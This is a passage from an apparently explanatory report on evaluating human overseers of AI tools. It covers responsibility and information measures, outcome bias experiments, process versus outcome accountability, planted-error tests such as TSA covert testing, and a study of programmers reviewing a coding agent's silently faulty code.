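The weaker students with the accurate system had almost four times as much influence as they should have had. Their joint d′ with the system was 2.0, below the 2.3 that the system achieved alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to students overestimating their own ability. An evaluator who took a high Resp as a sign of meaningful oversight would have rated these students above ones who sensibly deferred to the system.

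In the second experiment, 30 other students, all with a d′ of 1, used two systems that were equally sensitive but had different thresholds. One was the accurate system from the first experiment, and the students again had too much influence, at 43% against a theoretical 12%. The other system raised the alarm for about 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. With that system, their influence rose to 85%, against a theoretical 73%, and their joint d′ was 1.0, no better than their nominal ability without help. Their influence doubled because the designers' priorities were different, which is an outside factor for the inspector.

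Theoretical and measured Resp had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions in the two experiments, so the model was good at predicting where influence would be higher or lower. Its predicted values could still be wrong, as the gap between 12% and 46% shows, and six group averages are few for a correlation.

The researchers used questionnaires to measure how responsible students felt. Students rated from 1 to 7 how much they had relied on the system and how much it had contributed, and the researchers reversed the answers where necessary so that a higher score meant more personal responsibility. In the first experiment, the weaker students averaged 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the accurate one. Across the six conditions, average scores correlated closely with measured influence (0.94).

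Overseers' own estimates of how much they contribute may be unreliable. When Douer and Meyer analysed what influenced the students' ratings, the strongest factor was how good the students thought the system was, and their measured contribution mattered less. An overseer with an impressive-looking but unreliable tool might therefore misjudge their own contribution. The tasks were also short and simple, with feedback after every decision, which a clerk handling real claims rarely gets.

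### Measuring what the overseer adds about the truth

To measure quality, an evaluator has to bring the correct answer into the formula. If T is the correct answer, Y the tool's recommendation and Z the clerk's decision, the information that the clerk adds about the truth is

*I(T; Z | Y) = H(T | Y) − H(T | Y, Z)*

The first term is the uncertainty about the correct answer given the tool's recommendation. If the tool errs on 5% of each class, this is 0.29 bits. The second term is the uncertainty given both the recommendation and the clerk's decision. If the clerk overrides exactly the errors, the second term is 0, so the clerk adds the full 0.29 bits. Random overrides don't reduce the uncertainty, so they add 0 bits.

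The clerk in the second row of the table adds 0.07 bits of information without changing the accuracy. Half of this clerk's overrides are mistakes, but an overridden claim is ten times as likely as an average one to contain an error. The agency could use that information by sending overridden claims to a second reviewer.

The saboteur in the fourth row adds as much information as the perfect clerk, because someone who knew about the sabotage could get every case right by reversing the decisions. The measure captures how much the decisions reveal about the truth, not whether the clerk uses that knowledge well. An evaluator should therefore report it together with the change in accuracy, or with the change in harm from errors if some errors are worse than others.

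Like d′, this measure requires known answers. An evaluator needs either test cases with known faults or a rechecked sample that includes claims the clerk did not change, since rechecking only the overridden claims would miss the errors the clerk left alone. The sample must also be fairly large. Mutual information cannot be negative, so chance patterns in a small sample tend to make even a random clerk look slightly informed.

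Added information also depends on outside factors, even though it takes the truth into account. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct decisions. If the tool errs in 5% of cases, the reviewer's flags add 0.089 bits per case. If it errs in 0.5% of cases, they add 0.010 bits (own arithmetic). The reviewer's skill and d′ are the same at both error rates. Dividing by the total uncertainty that the tool leaves helps only partly, since the share the reviewer removes still falls from 31% to 21%. Added information is therefore better for measuring what an overseer contributes in a particular job than for comparing overseers whose tools fail at different rates.

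### How much control a bit of information can buy

An overseer has to observe something before acting on it, and there is a limit on how much each observed bit can help. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system's current state, while a closed-loop controller observes first and chooses its action accordingly. Touchette and Lloyd measure success by how far the controller reduces the entropy of the system's state. If X is the state before the action and C is the controller's choice, then

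*ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)*

ΔH(closed) is the entropy reduction achieved with observation, ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without it, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has gathered about the state. Each bit of that information allows at most one bit of reduction beyond ΔH(open).

The main example is a system that is in state 0 or 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. Without a sensor, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty about the state, because flipping an unknown state produces another unknown state. With a perfect sensor, it can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the system always ends in state 0. If the two states were equally likely at the start, the controller gains 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of uncertainty.

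The benefits clerk is in the same position if 0 stands for a correct recommendation and 1 for an error. The uncertainty about which recommendations are wrong is 0.29 bits per claim, so a clerk who can only accept or reverse them must observe at least that much information per claim to eliminate every error. If the clerk sees only a one-line summary that contains less information than this, even a diligent clerk can't eliminate every error.

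The proof treats a controller that has made an observation as a blind controller facing a smaller range of possible states. On average, the observation reduces the uncertainty from H(X) to H(X | C), and the difference is the information gathered. The action that follows can remove at most ΔH(open). Not knowing which action the controller chose can only add to the uncertainty that remains, so the total reduction is at most the information gathered plus ΔH(open).

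One detail in this argument affects how to read the limit. The longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specifies that ΔH(open) is the largest blind reduction from *any* starting distribution, not just the actual one. An invented example shows why. A machine is equally likely to be in any of four states, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and an operator has two procedures:

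- Procedure A moves states 1 and 2 to state 1, state 3 to state 2, and state 4 to state 3.
- Procedure B moves states 3 and 4 to state 1, state 1 to state 2, and state 2 to state 3.

An operator who picks either procedure blindly reduces the uncertainty by half a bit, to 1.5 bits. An operator who first learns whether the state is one of the first two, which is 1 bit of information, can always bring the machine to state 1 and so removes all 2 bits. With that one bit of information, the operator removes 1.5 bits more uncertainty than by acting blindly from the same start. The limit still holds, because procedure A removes 1 bit if the machine is known to be in state 1 or 2, so ΔH(open) is 1.

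Ashby's law limits overseers by the responses available to them, while this law limits them by what they can observe. Suppose an overpayment is equally likely to be any of four amounts. A clerk can make the right cut for each, but can only tell whether the overpayment is in the lower or upper half of the range, which is 1 of the 2 bits needed. Each cut shifts all the amounts equally, so cuts made without observing anything cannot reduce the uncertainty, and at least 1 bit of uncertainty must remain.

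Some systems also grow less predictable on their own. Touchette and Lloyd consider chaotic systems, in which small differences multiply at every step. If uncertainty grows by at least 1 bit per step whichever action the controller takes, the controller must gain at least 1 bit of information per step to keep the uncertainty from growing. An overseer who checks such a system less often must learn correspondingly more at each check.

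A controller that uses its information poorly will not reach the limit. Suppose the clerk's judgement of whether the tool has erred is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the tool is right, and the clerk always acts on that judgement. By the reasoning in Touchette and Lloyd's example of a noisy sensor, the final error rate is then 5%, whatever the tool's error rate. If the tool's error rate was also 5%, the clerk has obtained about 0.17 bits of information per claim without reducing the error rate (own arithmetic).

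Low entropy, like low variety, does not guarantee safety, since a tool that is always wrong is perfectly predictable. Touchette and Lloyd say that control requires the ability to limit entropy, but that this ability is not enough. Later work has widened the result. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar limits on physical entropy for repeated actions, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis to convex cost functions. A limit stated in terms of costs is more useful to an evaluator, who cares how bad the remaining errors are as well as how unpredictable they are.

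### Applying the measures to a single decision

Resp is an average over many decisions, so an investigator cannot calculate it for one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) introduces two measures for single events. It opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Several executives resigned, and whether they deserved to lose their jobs depends partly on how often such warnings were false and on what else people at the bank knew.

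The first measure is the person's share of the information behind the decision. It compares three probability estimates: one based only on the machine's information, one based only on the person's observations, and one that combines both correctly. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's, the larger the person's share. The second measure, "reasonability", rates how good the chosen action was given the combined estimate. The best available action scores 1, and any other action scores *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the difference between its expected value and that of the best action.

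In their worked example, 20% of cases are real problems and the machine raises an alarm. The alarm alone implies a 72% chance of a problem. The person sees strong evidence to the contrary, which alone implies a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the person contributed 79% of the information. Rejecting the alarm has an expected value of 7.6 points and accepting it −8.4, so the person rejects it. The problem turns out to be real, and the result is a loss of 20 points. The rejection still scores 1 for reasonability, because 8% of such rejections will end badly even when the person does everything right.

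This separates the quality of a decision from its result more directly than Resp does, but it requires much more information. An investigator has to know what the person saw, how reliable the machine was and what each outcome was worth. The units in which the investigator states those values also affect the score of every action except the best one. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the second-best action scores 78%. Restating the same payoffs in units a tenth as large would lower that score to about 9% (own arithmetic).

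*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses a causal model instead of entropy. It compares how an action and an alternative affect the probability of an unwanted outcome, such as a wrong decision. It also accounts for what each party could have known. Because the evaluator specifies the unwanted outcome, this approach can distinguish a helpful override from a harmful one, which Resp cannot. But the accuracy of the comparison depends on the causal model. The evaluator has to supply that model, including what would have happened if the person had acted differently.

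## Experiments on people who judge decisions after the result is known

Under Douer and Meyer's measure of reasonability, a sensible decision scores 1 even if it ends in a loss. But in experiments since the 1980s, participants rated the same decision lower when it turned out badly, even though they knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. Anyone who reviews an overseer's work after an accident is prone to the same bias.

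### Five experiments on outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988) note in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* that a result can properly change a judge's opinion if it reveals something that only the decision-maker knew. To rule this out, they gave participants all the relevant information the decision-maker had, including the probability of each possible result, and then told them the result.

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The instructions asked them to rate the quality of thinking behind each decision. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician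 decided to go ahead. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Each student rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the questionnaire. Across all matched pairs, students rated the successful version higher in 44% of cases, lower in 9% and the same in 46%. The table gives the average gap in the first four experiments. Its last column was calculated for this report.

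| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Average gap between good and bad results | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 | 6–8% |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money, −30 to 30 | 9.9 | 17% |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 4 | 25 | Physician's future competence, 0 to 100 | 3.4 | 3% |

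These modest shifts matter most for decisions near a dividing line, as in the bypass case, where the patient's death moved the average rating from mildly correct to neutral.

Students might have suspected that a physician knew more than the questionnaire stated. The gambles were meant to remove that suspicion, since a fair roulette wheel decided the result and there was nothing more to know. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants gave the choice to gamble an average rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also varied with results that never happened. They rated the choice of the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. An overseer who halts an AI system could likewise be judged by what the system would have done, if someone later works that out.

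The fourth experiment counted only people who said the outcome should not affect their rating, but it still did. In the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students similar questions. Four said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had given higher average ratings to decisions that ended well.

Baron and Hershey suspected that a result draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm, so that a death during surgery makes the risk of death seem more important. In the second experiment, participants also rated the importance of each argument for and against the decision. The ratings shifted as expected for surgery that a physician had chosen, but not for surgery that a patient had chosen or for diagnostic tests, so this can be only part of the explanation. Some people may also treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome showed that the physician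 "has good luck with his decisions".

In the fifth experiment, Baron asked 111 students in his own class on decision making whether they would let another student choose for them in a card game, where a red card paid $20 and a black card nothing. One deck had equal numbers of each colour, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the other student drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was a mistake after a red card, which suggested that the unknown deck had more red cards than black, but sensible after a black card. The student who lost had therefore decided better than the student who won. Yet 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the winner decide for them, and one became less willing. For the loser, three became more willing and 12 less.

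### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few to estimate the effect reliably. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online. Each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Participants had to answer questions about the case correctly before rating it.

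| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

The 2023 gaps were 1.10 standard deviations for physicians and 0.77 for patients (Cohen's *d*, which is unrelated to the d′ of signal detection). These are fairly large effects by the usual conventions. The average rating after a failure was still above zero, so participants on the whole still thought the operation had been the right choice. They also disagreed more after a failure. For physicians' decisions, the standard deviation of the ratings was 1.55 after a failure and 0.84 after a success. If an agency asks a single reviewer to judge a decision that ended badly, the verdict may therefore depend a good deal on which reviewer it picked.

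Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether the outcome *should* count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4 in every group, and only 44 people chose 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated successes higher, by 0.64 standard deviations, though with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. Most of the sample apparently saw nothing wrong with judging a decision by its result, which complicates the usual account of outcome bias as a lapse from people's own standards. However, participants answered this question after giving their rating, so they may have been defending that rating. Some may also have taken "the outcome" to include the risks known beforehand.

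Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible for a success (6.0 out of 7) than for a failure (5.5), the reverse of what Aiyer and colleagues had predicted. When the choice turned out well, participants were slightly more inclined to think that most people would have made it too. In an exploratory analysis, that belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias.

Neither study included people who rated the decision without knowing the result, so the findings cannot show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both.

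### Near misses

A lucky escape counts as a good result, so outcome bias should make people judge the decisions behind it too generously. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, describe near misses as events in which chance helped avert failure. They argue that managers learn less from near misses than from obvious failures because they evaluate them as successes and feel safer afterwards. In one of their experiments, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one also read a paragraph about near misses. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, so someone could fully accept the statistics and still feel safer after a near miss.

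*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the work to hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes its main finding that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur then underestimate the danger and take more risks.

The effect isn't universal. In *Close encounters*, Dillon discusses a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996, shortly before Hurricane Fran. The researchers looked for a "cry wolf" effect on evacuation and found none. Dillon's explanation is that people respond differently to different kinds of near miss, and that some kinds make them more likely to prepare.

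In the three-factor model of harm, a near miss often means that the overseer missed a hazard and something else prevented the damage. Suppose the benefits clerk approves a wrongful refusal, and the applicant's lawyer gets it reversed before the applicant loses any money. If the agency counts this as a good outcome, it credits the clerk with the lawyer's work. The reversal may suggest that missed errors do less damage than feared, but it is also direct evidence that the clerk misses errors. Statisticians can estimate the risk of rarer accidents from counts of near misses, provided that someone has recorded them as misses.

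### When a result is legitimate evidence

One objection is that evaluators outside the laboratory rarely know everything the decision-maker knew, so a bad result may be one of the few clues they have. Baron and Hershey agree, and consider it reasonable for a judge who knows only that a space shuttle was lost to start from the hypothesis that someone decided badly. They also accept that results deserve more weight when decision-makers have a motive to deceive evaluators about what they knew.

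Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all clerks are careful and half are careless, and that they handle similar claims. A careful clerk's decisions turn out wrong 2% of the time and a careless clerk's 10%. An evaluator who picks one decision at random and learns only that it was wrong should be 83% confident that the clerk is careless. If the decision was right, that confidence should fall only from 50% to 48% (own arithmetic). Without other information, it is therefore rational to become much more suspicious after one bad result but barely more trusting after one good one.

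The evaluator might then open the file and find that the clerk had read every document, that the documents supported the decision, and that the error came from a forged payslip nobody could have recognised. The result now adds nothing to the assessment, and marking the clerk down for it would be outcome bias. The evaluator should therefore give a result less weight as they learn more about what the overseer saw and did. An agency that logs which documents the clerk opened and what the AI tool displayed has less reason to rely on results than one that keeps only the final decisions.

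People can also use results to guide their next decision. A red card from an unknown deck is a reason to draw from it again, and a run of errors on one type of claim is a reason to check that type more closely. Learning from results in this way improves future decisions but doesn't make the earlier ones any worse.

The objection does not account for the experiments' findings, because participants had the relevant information and nothing about the roulette wheel was hidden from them. Some participants may not have believed what they read, but Baron and Hershey count unjustified disbelief as a bias too. The objection does limit what we can conclude from the experiments, because they test how people respond to results that carry no information, and most real results carry some. Evaluators may still give those results more weight than they deserve. One study that Aiyer and colleagues cite found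 that basketball coaches are more likely to change strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it gave them almost no information.

### Justifying the process or the result

What evaluators ask about also affects how people work. People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a decision, while those under outcome accountability answer only for how it turned out. Someone who oversees an AI system could face either or both.

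*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory research that mostly favours process accountability. In a 1996 experiment by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, participants judged other people's attitudes and gave probabilities for their answers. Those accountable for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning their stated confidence came closer to how often they were right. One proposed reason is that outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance, which Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

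Patil and colleagues see two problems with this research. Participants under process accountability usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they had to think broadly. Employees in a real organisation would know the approved procedure and might follow it even if it was poor. The experiments may also have treated the process and outcome groups differently in ways unrelated to accountability. People in the process groups typically expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests that someone valued their views, while those in the outcome groups often got only a cash bonus for accuracy.

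In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test, in which 1,850 volunteers forecast world events for ten months. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. The researchers gave everyone in the main comparison the same training in good forecasting practice, then randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

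Half of the process score came from behaviour that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from trained raters, who judged the written reasoning without seeing the forecast or the author's name. The Brier score measured accuracy by adding up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecast that gives 75% to the correct one of two possible answers scores 0.125.

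| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | Share of readings of a comment that led the reader to update a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the year. The gap was smaller for individual forecasters (0.018) and disappeared on a second measure of accuracy. The process group wrote more persuasive explanations, so it did more to inform other people. A group with no accountability did much worse (0.411, against 0.282 for its comparison group), but Chang and colleagues caution that they did not assign people to it at random.

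In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. A process measure that predicts good results can fail to produce them when it becomes the target. Feedback may explain part of the difference between groups, since the outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month and the process group received process scores only monthly.

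The experiment also used far more results than most overseers produce. A forecaster who rightly gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not, so a single score depends mostly on luck. Over 137 such independent questions, luck would typically move the average by only about 0.04 (own arithmetic). A benefits clerk whose decisions the agency regularly rechecks could build up a comparable record, but rewarding someone for results when they guard against one hazard a decade would mostly reward luck.

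Simpler tasks may favour process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability improved judgment when participants could weigh each clue separately, but not when they had to consider the clues in combination. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports a null result, as its title states.

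*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no overall difference between outcome and process accountability (−0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.03). People did better under outcome accountability on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and under process accountability on simple ones, by 0.96. This fits de Langhe and colleagues' pattern, but the numbers are questionable. The stated total is 1,080 participants, but the paper's own table adds up to 1,362. One experiment in that table has exactly the same group sizes as Chang and colleagues', and another has no one in the process group. The analysis also left out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates for lack of data. Only three experiments counted as simple, including one that asked people to invent product ideas. Results varied widely even within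 the two categories, so complexity cannot fully explain them.

Sluga's *Hour of Judgment* summarises research in which people who knew beforehand that they would have to justify themselves thought more self-critically, at least when they did not know what their audience wanted to hear. People who learned this only after committing themselves tended to defend what they had already done. Sluga notes that one well-known result of this kind, in which accountability made people stick with failing projects, has since failed to replicate. If the pattern holds, an agency that demands explanations only after something goes wrong will mostly hear people defend their decisions.

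### Hiding the result and other remedies

Some participants rejected outcomes as a criterion but used them anyway, which suggests that telling evaluators about outcome bias is not enough. The surest remedy is to keep the result from the reviewer. The raters in Chang and colleagues' experiment were in effect blinded, because they read the reasoning while the question was still open and could use it to update their own forecasts. The experiment did not compare them with raters who knew the answers, so it shows that blinded review is workable on a large scale but not how much it improves the ratings.

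Reviewers can also guess a result that nobody tells them. Baron and Hershey point out that policies that turn out well seldom lead to a commission of inquiry, so being asked to review a decision is a hint that it ended badly. An agency that wants blinded reviews of its clerk's decisions would have to mix harmful cases with harmless ones and remove anything dated after the decision. Blinding would also hide from reviewers anything the result could legitimately reveal. To avoid this, reviewers could record a rating first, then learn the result and explain any change. A reviewer who lowered a rating would have to name the fact that the result revealed.

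Writing down criteria beforehand could plausibly reduce this bias, but there is little direct evidence that it does. If a bad result makes some arguments seem weightier, fixing their weights in advance should prevent that. But Baron and Hershey found this shift in only some of their cases, so fixed weights would probably remove only part of the bias. The criteria also have to be specific. Participants accepted roughly the rule "judge the decision, not the outcome" and then broke it, whereas the answer to "did the clerk open the medical report before approving the refusal?" doesn't depend on what happened next. Even with specific criteria, reviewers can end up rewarding the wrong things, as the forecasting experiment suggests.

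The evidence for comparing cases side by side is indirect. Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of each case, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. The bias was larger in the 2023 study, where each person saw only one version. This fits the idea that comparison helps people to be consistent, but the two studies also differed in their participants and in many other ways. Aiyer and colleagues mention a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before the rating reduced outcome bias. A reviewer of the benefits clerk's decisions could pair each one that ended badly with one that was made on similar evidence and ended well, and would have to justify any difference between the two ratings from what was in the files.

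## Testing human overseers with planted errors

The benefits agency can test whether the clerk would catch a mistake by its AI tool without waiting for a real one. It can slip a claim with a known fault into the clerk's queue, record what the clerk does, and withdraw the claim before it affects anyone. The agency knows the right answer in advance, so whoever scores the clerk won't be swayed by a surprising result.

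In the three-factor model of harm, planting errors fixes the hazard rate, because the agency chooses how many faults each clerk faces. It also removes the effect of luck after a miss, because the test ends with the clerk's decision. This makes comparing overseers much quicker. In the earlier example, overseer A missed 10% of hazards and overseer B missed 50%, and it would have taken around 75 years without harm to reach odds of 20 to 1 that A was in charge. If whichever overseer is in charge faces ten planted errors and misses one, the odds are already about 40 to 1 in favour of A (own arithmetic).

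Planted errors measure only the detection rate, so the test also needs sound cases to measure the false-alarm rate. The evaluator needs both rates to calculate d′. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes how to build both kinds of case for testing AI chatbots on chemistry problems, and the same reasoning applies to human reviewers. Each faulty case is a copy of a verified sound one with exactly one fact changed. If the wording or length also changed, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the reviewer had reacted to the error or to those other differences.

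Lavinda also scores noticing a fault separately from correcting it. In a small pilot, a chatbot noticed a unit error in the scale of an experiment but kept a conclusion that held only for the wrong scale. A clerk could notice that a payslip comes from the wrong year and still calculate the wrong award.

### Covert tests at airports

Bombs in luggage are so rare that safe flights are almost no evidence that screeners are good at finding them. In the United States, undercover testers therefore try to get guns and simulated explosives past Transportation Security Administration screeners. In 2015 ABC News reported, citing officials briefed on the results, that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. If the tests were independent, the true failure rate was probably between 88% and 99% (own arithmetic).

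The government keeps the official figures classified. Roth (2015), the inspector general whose auditors ran the tests, told Congress in *TSA* that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across eight airports. The failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error, so they reflect the performance of the whole checkpoint and not only of the person watching the screen. The inspector general's office again reported weaknesses at checkpoints in DHS OIG (2017) and in checked baggage screening in *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (DHS OIG, 2022). Without the figures, outsiders cannot tell whether detection improved in between.

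One complaint about such tests is that they are unfairly hard. John Pistole, a former head of the TSA, told a House hearing that testers know the agency's protocols and can hide items in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could manage. That would be a serious flaw in a test meant to estimate how often real attackers succeed. The complaint does not seem to apply to the 2015 round, because Roth said the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training.

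Local airport staff ran the TSA's own tests of its screeners, and a team from headquarters repeated some of the same scenarios as a check. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, compared the two sets of results using about 12,000 tests from the 2017 fiscal year and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught fewer items when the headquarters team ran the test, and the gap was wider than the TSA's standard allowed. For checked baggage, the gap was within the standard.

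Screeners passed every local test that GAO's staff watched and failed many of the headquarters ones. The staff saw some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the local official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during a test. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised tests because the testers always used the same bag. Yet the TSA was reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of how well screeners performed.

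The tests also varied in difficulty. About 80 local teams assembled their own fake bombs and test bags, buying some of the materials themselves, and TSA officials acknowledged that differences among them could make an item easier or harder to find. An airport with a high detection rate might have had good screeners, fake bombs that were easy to spot, or a test bag that the screeners recognized.

A failed test does not show why the person failed, so testers had to attribute each failure to a lack of knowledge, a lack of skill, or not giving a procedure enough importance. Headquarters testers told GAO that they chose one of these by default after ruling out the other two. The TSA was also slow to fix the weaknesses that covert tests found. Its inspection office had submitted nine of them to an agency-wide process for resolving them, but by September 2018 none had been formally resolved.

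### Threat images on the X-ray screen

Covert tests need a tester, a bag and a journey to the airport, so each screener faces only a few. Threat image projection is a much easier way to plant errors. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who flag it then see a message that the threat was fictional, and those who clear the bag see a message that they missed it. No tester is needed, so each screener can build up hundreds of results during ordinary shifts.

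Projected images are convenient, but they test only whether a screener can read a screen, not whether a colleague then searches the right pocket of the bag. Screeners may also learn to recognise the library's images or the slightly artificial way the software blends them into the luggage. An airport that uses both methods can compare the results. If a screener catches most projected bombs but real test bags still get through, the search procedure may be poor.

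The benefits agency could copy the technique by occasionally showing the clerk an altered recommendation on a genuine claim and revealing the change as soon as the clerk decides. The applicant would wait a few seconds longer, and the agency would learn whether the clerk catches errors, which it cannot learn from the ordinary log of decisions.

### People miss rare targets more often

A detection rate is calculated the same way however common faults are, but their frequency affects how people behave. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures loosely modelled on X-rayed baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

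Later experiments by Wolfe and others suggest that when targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell targets from clutter (d′) seems to stay roughly the same, while their threshold for saying "yes" rises. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, proposed instead that people get used to pressing "no" and do so before they can stop themselves. When their volunteers could take back an answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. In later experiments with harder pictures, many misses remained even when people could correct themselves, so hasty button presses seem to be only part of the explanation.

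The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped known cancers and cancer-free cases into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where very few women have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. When radiologists read the same cases in a special session in which half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

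The quickest way to collect results is to give a reviewer a batch in which half the cases are faulty, but based on these figures, such a batch could make the miss rate look less than half as high as it is in daily work. Test designers can still use the results to compare two overseers who take the same batch.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested people overseeing a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs from instructions. They recruited 44 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, but left six pilot participants and two people with incomplete sessions out of the analysis. Of the remaining 36, six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced.

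Each person completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent delivered one correct program, one with a silent fault and one with a visible fault. Participants could hand in a program only after it passed an automatic check. Programs with visible faults failed the check and came with a comment describing the problem, while those with silent faults passed. The researchers told everyone that the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the program met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

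Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent faults with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures with confidence ratings, their confidence that the program met all the requirements was 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the fault than when they had not. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done, but their confidence ratings in the second round were no better at separating good work from bad. Asking clerks how sure they are would therefore help an agency very little in choosing which decisions to recheck.

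The researchers also traced how far each review got, using the code people ran, their messages to the agent and video from their glasses.

| Where the review of a silent fault ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
| Only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checks on a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Evidence of the fault on screen, but misread | 5 |
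| Fault recognised but not repaired | 4 |
| Fault repaired after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fault repaired some other way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more checking than they had to, so laziness is a poor explanation for most of the failures. The largest group checked in ways that could not have exposed the fault. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a gym member's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have exposed this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero and was not. A measure that counted checks would have scored the two tests equally.

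Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found a similar habit outside the laboratory. They interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at one large technology company, and report that developers sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. The silent faults in the experiment were designed so that this shortcut would miss them.

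### Which signs of effort tracked success

With planted errors, an evaluator can also check other process measures, because the evaluator knows which reviews succeeded. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded participants' typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate.

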